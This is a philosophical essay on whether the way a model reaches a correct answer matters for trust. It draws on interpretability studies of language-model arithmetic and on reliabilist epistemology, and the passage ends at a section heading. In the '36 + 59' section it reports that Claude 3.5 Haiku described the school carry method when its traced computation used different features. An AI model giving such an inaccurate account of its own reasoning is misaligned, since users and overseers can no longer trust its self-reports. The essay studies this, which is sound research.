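# Does It Matter for Trust How a Model Reached a Correct Answer?

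## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. Much of it starts from the observation that a correct answer can come from good reasoning, bad reasoning or none. In school exams, teachers take marks off for bad reasoning even when the answer is correct. It is less obvious whether users of an AI model should trust it less for bad reasoning, since they mostly want the answer.

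Suppose we ask four AI models whether 7,387 is a prime number, and all four correctly answer "no". A prime number is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself.

One model finds that 83 times 89 is 7,387. This gives it a valid argument, because if the multiplication is right, the conclusion must be right too.

Another model adds up rough rules without finding the factors. Only about one in nine numbers of this size is prime, which counts heavily towards "no". But 7,387 is odd, doesn't end in 5 and doesn't divide by 3, and each of those facts counts towards "yes". The total is still "no", but only narrowly, because about four in ten numbers of this size that pass the same checks are prime. Each rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that responds to part of a problem and is often but not always right. Heuristic aggregation means reaching an answer by adding up many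 heuristics.

Another model identifies primes by checking for a comma. It learned from quizzes whose author happened to write every prime without a comma and every other number with one. The comma is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but not in general. On those quizzes the comma model scores 100%, the same as the factoring model and much better than the model that adds up rules.

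The remaining model picks "yes" or "no" at random and happens to pick "no".

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who complains that a model "didn't really work it out" could mean several things. One is that the model's "no" wasn't justified, meaning that it wasn't well founded, even if it was true. Whether the answer was justified depends only on what went on in the model, regardless of whether anyone read the output. The factoring model's answer looks justified and the random model's doesn't. The other two models' answers are harder to classify.

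A different complaint concerns the user, who reads "no" on a screen and believes it. Whether that belief is justified depends at least partly on the user's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two cases. If a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you are clearly justified in believing it. If a stranger tells you the same thing, it's much less clear that you are, even though the stranger may have watched the whole match. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable or only needs to lack reasons for doubt.

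Software can take the friend's place. In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) describes a driver who gets a Google Maps alert about a traffic jam on the usual road home. The driver can justifiably believe the alert and take another route, although learning algorithms of this kind are often too complex for anyone to follow from data to output. Grindrod classes such beliefs with those people get from instruments, but doesn't extend the point to every algorithm. If a dating site rates two people as well matched, for example, that is no good reason to believe that they are. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2024) thinks that beliefs gained by talking with an AI belong neither with those from instruments nor with those from human testimony. On either view, the user's grounds for believing an answer can differ from the model's grounds for giving it. A user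 who has checked a thousand of the comma model's answers and found them correct has decent grounds for believing its answer to the next question by the same quiz author, whether or not commas are good evidence about primes.

Trust can also concern a model's future answers. Suppose someone else sets the next quiz and leaves out the commas. The comma model will call every number prime, while the factoring model will work as before. Nobody could have predicted this from the correct answer about 7,387 or from a perfect score on the old quizzes. This kind of trust matters most for epistemic deference, which means adopting a source's answer because of the source's standing, without judging the matter oneself.

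With people, too, trust has to vary by subject. Most people are very reliable about which music they like, but some are much less reliable about politics. With AI models, however, users may not know when a system has moved from competence to failure, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026). The philosopher Duede goes further and argues that a record of past successes can't by itself justify believing that a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) is reliable.

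### Does a model have to believe anything?

Epistemologists usually apply the word "justified" to beliefs, and people disagree about whether AI models have any. One way to avoid this dispute is to define belief functionally. On this definition, a model believes that 7,387 isn't prime if it is in some state that leads it to treat the number consistently as not prime in its answers, bets and decisions across many situations.

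That can be partly tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They inferred the model's supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were good for highly capable models, scoring roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a measure of how often they put the responses in the right order, and much less accurate for weaker models.

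So the word "belief" is useful for predicting what strong models do, at least in these settings. But the beliefs need not be good ones, since a model that consistently bet on "no" because of a comma could pass the same test.

Sources differ in how cautiously they attribute beliefs to language models. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends describing what models can do in functional terms and not treating fluent prose as evidence of beliefs or desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs under a wide range of philosophical accounts, though it concedes that they might not under a theory that ties belief closely to human psychology.

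Most of the practical worries still apply even if models believe nothing. A cook can ask whether a meat thermometer's reading justifies believing that the roast is done, and whether to rely on the thermometer next time, even though it has no beliefs.

### Justification, knowledge and reliability

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable or well founded, and a justified belief can be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005), Julia believes that her birthday is July 15 because her birth certificate, her medical records and her whole family agree on it. If someone got the date wrong when she was born, her belief is false but still justified.

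Philosophers distinguish propositional justification, which is having good reasons for a belief whether or not one holds it, from doxastic justification, which is holding the belief because of those reasons. *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Alice, who has evidence that house prices will rise but hasn't thought it through or drawn any conclusion. She has propositional justification for believing that prices will rise, but to have doxastic justification she would need to form that belief on the right grounds.

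Knowledge requires more than a true belief. Hal, a hypochondriac, is convinced that he has a fatal illness, though no doctor has told him so, and he happens to be right. His belief is true, but he doesn't know that he is ill. Adding justification to the definition seemed for a while to be enough, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge. In a well-known case of this kind, Henry drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight gives him good reason for this true belief, but most epistemologists deny that he knows, because any of the fakes would have misled him. They don't agree on what to add to the definition.

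Epistemologists call a way of forming beliefs reliable if it yields mostly true ones. Recognising a friend across the breakfast table is reliable, unlike guessing who is ringing the doorbell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) leaves the required share of true beliefs vague, though it should be well above half and needn't be 100%. One can count only how often the process gets things right in the actual world, or also include how it would do in other possible circumstances. Whether a process counts as reliable can depend on this choice, since the comma model is perfect on the quizzes that exist but useless on ones that somebody could easily have written.

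Internalism and externalism are views about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends on what the believer can grasp by reflection (or, some say, on the believer's mental life as a whole). Externalists deny this. Suppose two travellers glance at identical-looking station clocks and both conclude it is ten past eight. One clock works and the other stopped last week. If nothing else differs between the travellers, an internalist has to treat their beliefs as equally justified. An externalist can say that only the traveller with the working clock has a justified belief.

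Three groups of epistemologists would each examine something different in the four models. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, so a reliabilist would look at how often factoring, adding up rules or reading commas leads to the truth. Other theorists study the basing relation, which is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. They would look at whether the model answered "no" because of the factors. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. Virtue epistemologists take knowledge to be success that comes from the knower's own competence or good intellectual character, so they would look at whether the correct answer came from skill with numbers or from lucky circumstances.

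### How a language model produces an answer

The AI models in question are mostly language models, programs that continue a text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a score for every token that could come next. In training, it predicts the next token over and over in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to make the token that came next more likely. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. Lin points out that this further training changes the same weights rather than just adding a filter on top. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

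Training favours whatever lowers the prediction error. Nobody gives the model a rule about prime numbers, so if commas lower the error, the model may learn to rely on commas. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that the training task reveals little about how a model performs it.

The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Many layers contain neurons, small units that each combine incoming numbers and pass on a signal if the result is high enough. Other layers bring in information from earlier in the text, so that "bank" after "water" and "fish" means the side of a river. Every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token. At the end, the model converts that list into logits, which are scores for each possible next token.

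A standard formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose "no" scores 3, "yes" scores 1 and every other token scores far lower. Then "no" gets about 88% and "yes" about 12%. The program can either take the top token every time or draw one at random in these proportions. If it draws at random, this model will answer "yes" about one time in eight, so chance can affect the answer at the last step.

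A model can also write out reasoning before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so earlier steps can affect the final answer. *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares two ways that GPT-3.5, now an old model, responded to mathematical questions. When the model answered at once, the essay expresses confidence that it had not gone through the proof of the theorem, and suggests more tentatively that such answers usually repeat what human texts say. When the model reasoned first, the written steps probably influenced the result. This isn't certain, because a model could settle on "no" because of an irrelevant detail such as a comma and still write a neat factorisation above its answer. The faithfulness of stated reasoning is the extent to which it reports what actually produced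 the answer.

Researchers can find out what produced an answer by interfering with the model. They switch off a neuron or some other component, run the same question again and see whether the answer changes. If switching off the component that responds to commas changes the answer from "no" to "yes", the "no" depended on the comma. Researchers couldn't learn this just by observing the component, because it could be active whenever commas appear and still have no effect on the answer.

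Turning a component up works on the same principle. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment that Templeton and colleagues ran on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had found a pattern of activity that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

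Switching off a single neuron can disturb much more than the researcher meant to test, because one neuron often helps represent dozens or hundreds of different things. A result for one task also may not hold for another, because the same model can use crude heuristics alongside more general procedures.

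## How language models add two numbers

The model that judged 7,387 by adding up rough rules was hypothetical, but real language models do arithmetic in a similar way. Researchers have most closely studied sums that a model answers at once, without written working or a calculator. In ordinary use, a model can often write out the steps or run a short program instead, and it then reaches the answer differently. Immediate answers are still a good test case, because most people know how to do these sums properly and can ask whether the model does them that way.

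Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", rather than by recalling sums memorised in training or applying the column method taught in schools. Their paper introduced the phrase for arithmetic, though a post about a model trained on the board game Othello also used it that year.

### 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt consisted of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the answer, 158, all at once rather than digit by digit.

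To find which parts of the model matter for solving "226 − 68 =", the researchers used a method called activation patching. They first ran the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of each part. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" but replaced one part's activity with its recorded activity from the other prompt. If the swap made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that part mattered. The parts that mattered most make up what researchers call a circuit. In this circuit, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the model then raise the score of the right answer.

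To see whether the circuit was enough by itself, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with an average over all the arithmetic prompts, which removes any information about the particular sum. They then calculated

share reproduced = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(whole model) − S(nothing))

where S is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, and "nothing" means that they had averaged out every part. The result was 0.96 across the four operations, so by this measure the circuit reproduces 96% of the model's behaviour. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough. The neurons differ by operation, and roughly 45% of the important ones for each operation matter for that operation alone.

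Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, to certain digits or to two equal numbers. No single pattern is enough to identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but the problem fits several of them. Each matching neuron slightly raises the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score.

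Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns by looking at plots of neuron activity, then used a program to check each important neuron against the list. A neuron matched a pattern if there was enough overlap between the sums that activated it most and the sums that fit the pattern. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation were heuristic neurons.

A neuron can match a pattern without affecting the answer, so the researchers also switched neurons off to measure their effect. When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums that fit it fell from 95% to 66% on average. It fell less on other sums. The model still got many of the matching sums right, partly because other heuristics supported the same answers. In another test, the researchers removed neurons from several heuristics relevant to each sum. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer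 brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of important neurons at random reduced it much less.

Llama 3 8B still gets some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong. But some neurons fail to respond to a sum that fits their pattern, or boost the right answer only weakly, and the total boost to the right answer was slightly lower when the model got the sum wrong. This slight difference in averages can't explain every error, but it suggests that errors come more from weak rules than from missing ones.

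Someone who has mastered column subtraction and gets 226 − 68 right will very probably get 227 − 68 right too. This is less certain for a model that relies on a bag of heuristics, because the new problem activates a somewhat different set of neurons.

A model can answer the same arithmetic problem differently depending on how it is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75% in plain symbols and 65% as word problems. They also found that the model uses a core of the same neurons for all three formats. They then took questions that the model had answered correctly as code or as a word problem but incorrectly in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures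 in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

So the model seems to have much the same rules available in each format but doesn't always activate them properly. But these neurons are in the layers where the model forms the answer, so the copying may have carried over part of the answer. It's also unclear how consistent the neurons' roles are, since on average only 31% of them matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats.

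Models that write a long number in several tokens may add in yet another way. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies models that add several numbers and write the sum token by token. It describes the model's state at each position using the sum of that column, the carry from the column to the right and the digit to be written. This is much closer to the method taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their results might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time.

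### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture of rules in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They used features rather than single neurons to trace how it adds 36 and 59. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "the sum ends in 5".

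"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path makes a rough estimate, combining features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to reach a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the exact last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as most people have. Together, the two paths give 95.

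"Near 92" is vague, but suppose it means between 88 and 97. Those are ten consecutive whole numbers, and only one of them ends in 5. So we can write the calculation as an argument:

- The sum is between 88 and 97.
- The sum ends in 5.
- Therefore the sum is 95.

The argument is valid, like the one from the factors of 7,387, but its premises can be wrong. If the rough path had put the sum between 78 and 87, an equally valid argument would have led to 85. The range also has to be narrow enough to contain only one number that ends in 5. A range from 83 to 97, for example, contains both 85 and 95.

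Heuristic aggregation can therefore support an answer in very different ways. The rough rules about 7,387 only made "no" more likely than "yes", whereas the rules about 36 + 59, if correct, allow only 95 as the answer.

The model adds scores rather than writing down premises, but addition can do roughly the job of the word "and" in an argument. Suppose a simplified model has 199 possible answers, from 0 to 198. The rough path adds 5 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path adds 5 to every number that ends in 5. With only the rough path, the softmax formula gives 95 a probability of about 9%, the same as the nine other numbers in the range. With only the last-digit path, 95 gets about 5%. With both, it gets 84%. The softmax is exponential, so adding scores multiplies their effects, and a number that satisfies both conditions becomes far more probable than numbers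 that satisfy only one.

The real circuit is more complicated. Beckmann and Queloz describe another mechanism in it, which determines that the sum's last two digits are 95 and so provides most of the answer by itself. The tracing method also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues studied a simplified replacement for the model, then checked the results by intervening in the model itself. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

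Lindsey and colleagues found good evidence that the last-digit rule is more than a memory of particular sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" becomes active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. The model also uses the feature in academic citations, such as when it predicts that volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal that started around 1960, appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

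The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer, they found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests the explanation didn't match the computation because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without that guidance.

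The reply was partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But a teacher who read it would think the model used a method that works for numbers of any length, and would expect it to succeed on sums where the rough path might fail. Written reasoning can be unfaithful in other ways, but here the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it.

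### When more rules help

It may seem that a pile of unreliable rules must be unreliable too. Whether this is so depends on how the rules go wrong.

Suppose three rules each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each rule alone. With eleven such rules, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

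If the three rules always make the same mistakes, however, the majority is right just 70% of the time, the same as a single rule. Adding rules can even lower accuracy. If each rule is right only 40% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

Most of the rules a language model uses in arithmetic don't favour one answer. "The sum ends in 5" fits twenty of the 199 possible sums of two numbers below 100, so it can't identify the sum by itself. It helps because it excludes different wrong answers than the rough estimate does. Combining rules that complement one another in this way can help far more than combining the votes of three people who all try to answer the same question.

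The two paths for 36 + 59 can still share an error, because both start from the model's reading of the two numbers. If an early layer treated 36 as 38, the rough path would put the sum near 94, the last-digit path would make it end in 7, and the two would agree on 97. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the answer was right. How far to trust such an answer therefore depends on what the paths have in common, as well as how many there are.

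### Addition by rotation

Some networks learn a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13.

As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the network first memorised all its training examples but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%, a change called grokking. This happened only when the training procedure penalised large weights, which discourages storing many separate facts. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different times and found that the general method had been developing gradually before the sudden change, and that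 accuracy rose once the network lost its memorised answers.

The method treats numbers as rotations. The network places each number *a* on a circle, at *a*/113 of a full turn from the starting point. To add *b*, it turns by a further *b*/113 of a circle. It can do this with ordinary multiplication and addition, because school trigonometry gives the position after two turns from the positions after each of them:

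cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

The sine has a matching formula. A turn of 126/113 ends at the same place as a turn of 13/113, so the network doesn't need a separate step for subtracting 113. Finally, for each possible answer *c*, the network turns back by *c* and uses the cosine to score how close it gets to the starting point. The cosine is highest, at 1, when it returns exactly to the start.

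One circle isn't precise enough. For 55 + 71, the right answer 13 scores 1 but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, and a little noise could reverse their order. So the network uses several circles, which turn at different speeds, and adds up the results. If we leave out the weight that each circle has, the formula is

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over the speeds *k*. Suppose there are two circles, with speeds 1 and 50. (These speeds are just for illustration.) On the fast circle, 14 scores −0.94, which rules it out. The fast circle has its own near miss, because 65 scores 0.998 on it, but on the slow circle 65 scores −0.97. In total, 13 gets 2 while 14 and 65 get less than 0.1 each. The number 22 still gets 1.87, so it's worth adding more circles. The network that Beckmann and Queloz describe adds up five.

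This is the most elegant method so far, but its last step is the same as in the bag of heuristics. Several signals, none of which is enough alone, each raise the scores of some answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

### Where heuristics end and an algorithm begins

So adding up partial signals can't be what separates heuristics from an algorithm. A method that looks messy may not be a bag of heuristics either. Networks can also learn multiplication modulo a prime, and researchers thought for some time that they did this in a less orderly way than addition, using a jumble of every possible speed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to analysing the networks with mathematical tools that suit addition. It reports that tools suited to multiplication reveal a clean method that turns multiplication into addition.

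The trick resembles multiplying with logarithms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

The heuristics in Llama 3 may also be parts of an algorithm that nobody has recognised. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns that people find easy to identify. Heuristics and algorithms already overlap somewhat, since "the sum ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, much as a position on a circle repeats with every turn. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which large language models combine such repeating signals when they add. But Llama 3's errors are evidence against a hidden algorithm that covers every case, unless the model has one and often fails to carry it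 out.

A more useful way to distinguish an algorithm from a set of heuristics is to ask whether something guarantees that the method works in every case. In the rotation formula, the right answer scores the maximum of 1 on every circle, and because 113 is prime, no other answer can do so on any circle. Anyone can prove this without running the network. Nobody has a comparable proof that Llama 3's heuristics will pick out the right answer for every subtraction. The method that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59 is a good pair of heuristics unless someone shows that the rough path always narrows the sum to the correct ten numbers and that the last digit is always right, which would make it an algorithm for two-digit addition.

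A proof about a formula applies to a network only as far as the network follows the formula. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set a standard that requires researchers to verify both the algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, including in rare cases, with no known failures. They trained a small model to add whole numbers that meets this standard. Rare cases matter when adding numbers because a carry sometimes has to pass through a long row of nines, which training examples may hardly ever include.

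Testing can sometimes give the same assurance without knowledge of the method. Addition modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a computer could test the network on all of them in a moment. If every answer were right, it would hardly matter for trust whether the network used rotations or a memorised table. Knowing the method becomes valuable when there are too many possible questions to test, as is usual with language models.

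### A motley mix

Arithmetic is unusually tidy, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model as a whole is a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can develop for the same task, so the model keeps memorised text, crude shortcuts and general procedures together. Many of them run at the same time when the model answers a question. They may support one another, compete or supply different pieces of the answer, and no central part seems to select which ones are used. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

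Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They found that the model first identified the state as Texas and then identified the capital of Texas as Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route to "Austin" that skipped this reasoning. Both routes contributed to the correct answer at the same time, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real one.

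An experiment by Merullo and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, gives broader evidence for the mix. Some of a model's weights affect its performance on many kinds of input, while others matter for only a few. When Merullo and colleagues removed the specialised weights, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that memorised material and general procedures are partly physically separate in the model, even though both contribute to its answers.

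Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even wide success doesn't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles, which they think trust ultimately requires, or on many shallow rules. They add that even if researchers find a sound procedure inside a model, other mechanisms may still outweigh it.

The second worry has some experimental support. Researchers who studied how models judge simple logical arguments found a circuit that tracks whether the conclusion follows, along with mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible. A model readily accepts that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It's less likely to accept that some apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. This conclusion also follows, but the absurd content lowers its score and outweighs the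 effect of the sound procedure.

The first worry seems too strong, because success on the right questions can help show how a model reaches its answers. A model that accepts the argument about fruits might be responding to logic or to plausibility. Arguments that are valid but absurd, or plausible but invalid, would settle which, but a thousand more like the one about fruits wouldn't. Similarly, sums with long rows of carries test addition better than another thousand sums like 36 + 59. To choose such questions, though, a tester needs some idea of which mechanisms the model might be using.

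## The clairvoyant and the man with a thermometer in his head: is reliability enough?

A bag of heuristics may get most sums right without containing anything a teacher would accept as a method. Process reliabilists think this can be good enough, because they judge a belief by how often the process behind it leads to the truth. Some critics object with cases in which a reliable process doesn't seem to justify a belief, and others with cases in which an unreliable process does.

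### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, tried to explain when a belief is justified without using words such as "reasonable" or "evidence", which would assume part of the answer. He argues that a belief isn't justified just because it couldn't be false. In his example, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of muddled thinking. His belief can't be false, since mathematical truths never are, but it isn't justified. Similarly, the model that answered "no" about 7,387 at random couldn't have been wrong, since 7,387 couldn't have been prime, but its answer wasn't well founded.

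The problem with Nelson's belief is how he formed it. Muddled thinking, wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman therefore proposes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. A hiker who clearly sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it far away, because people make fewer mistakes about things they see clearly and close up.

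Reasoning needs a separate rule, because even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman asks only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly gives true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. The theory then has two rules:

- A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable process that doesn't start from other beliefs, such as seeing.
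- A belief is also justified if it comes directly from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, provided that those beliefs are justified.

No other beliefs are justified. A justified belief therefore needs a sound history all the way back, though the believer doesn't have to remember it. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence.

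Goldman admits in a note that long chains of reasoning are a problem for his theory. If each step of an argument is 95% reliable and a mistake at any step ruins the conclusion, a 14-step argument reaches the truth only 49% of the time, yet his rules still count its conclusion as justified. He replies that the theory describes people's ordinary notion of justification, which they formed without thinking about such cases. That is a reasonable defence of a descriptive theory, but somebody who relies on a model's long chain of thought needs the whole chain to be reliable.

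Goldman also added a condition about evidence that the believer ignores. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones keeps believing his memories. A reliable process produced these beliefs, but it seems wrong to call them justified. So Goldman requires that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have made them give up the belief. Jones had one, since he could have taken his parents' story into account. Goldman admits that "available" is vague. He means it to include thinking through evidence one already has, but not gathering all the new evidence one could find.

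### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour published a series of cases about clairvoyants who correctly believe that the President is in New York City. Hauptli (2013) goes through them in order in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her a lot of evidence that clairvoyance doesn't exist. Goldman's extra condition can deal with all three cases, because each clairvoyant ignores evidence that should have changed their mind.

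Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, quotes the case of Norman in full. Under conditions that usually hold, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or his own possession of it. One day he becomes convinced that the President is in New York City, again without any evidence either way. The belief is true, and it comes from his clairvoyance under conditions in which it is completely reliable.

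BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified, because Norman is unaware that his power is reliable. He asks us to imagine that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on either this belief or his clairvoyant one, it would be rational to choose the belief about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance never fails.

*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey, 2022) recounts a case from Keith Lehrer that involves no supernatural powers. Without Mr Truetemp's knowledge, a surgeon implants a device in his head that combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that makes him think of the current temperature. Truetemp is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often. The device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection, and he never checks them against a thermometer. He thinks, correctly,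 that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

A person is in a similar position if they type a sum into an unfamiliar app and believe whatever answer appears, without any general reason to trust apps of that kind.

Goldman first replied to BonJour that Norman does have evidence against having such a power. This seems weak, because BonJour explicitly says that Norman has none, and Zalabardo notes that Goldman later became less confident of the reply. Zalabardo suggests that readers can't help disbelieving in clairvoyance, even in a story where it works. If so, they may deny that Norman knows where the President is because they don't really accept that his power is reliable. In *Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis replaces clairvoyance with an unnamed "process P", and thinks that readers then have no clear intuition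 either way. This weakens the Norman case as evidence more than it weakens Truetemp, because a thermometer connected to a brain is easy to believe in.

Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, objects that Lehrer's story leaves out too much, and compares it with studies of real people who acquired new perceptual faculties. Such people go through a great deal of mental adjustment, so a realistic Truetemp might soon stop finding his temperature thoughts strange. But by then he would probably also have noticed that they were accurate, and Lehrer wanted a case without that evidence.

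Other reliabilists have changed the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, approved-list reliabilists hold that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by whether its cause resembles something on one of the lists. Most people distrust other powers that resemble clairvoyance, so they judge Norman's belief to be unjustified. This explains the judgement well, but the judgement could still be wrong. An AI system that works in an unfamiliar way could fail the same test just because nothing like it is on anyone's list.

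Jack Lyons adds the requirement that a belief not based on conscious reasoning must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. A surgeon's device fails this requirement, and so does Norman's power if he acquired it recently, as Lyons thinks readers assume. But Norman might have been born with the power and learned to use it as a child without ever thinking about its reliability. Lyons would then have to accept his belief, and BonJour's complaint would be just as strong. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) concludes that several reliabilist replies fail and looks instead for a reason for such believers to doubt how they came by their beliefs.

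BonJour's requirement may be too strict, though. Hauptli quotes an objection from Robert Fogelin about the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Most people have never heard of this sense, and many believe there are only five. They can still tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, and it would be strange to call them irresponsible for believing it. Unlike Norman, they have a lifetime of finding their legs where they expected them. This suggests that Norman's problem is having no sign that his beliefs of this kind turn out true, rather than not understanding where they come from.

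### The victims of a demon

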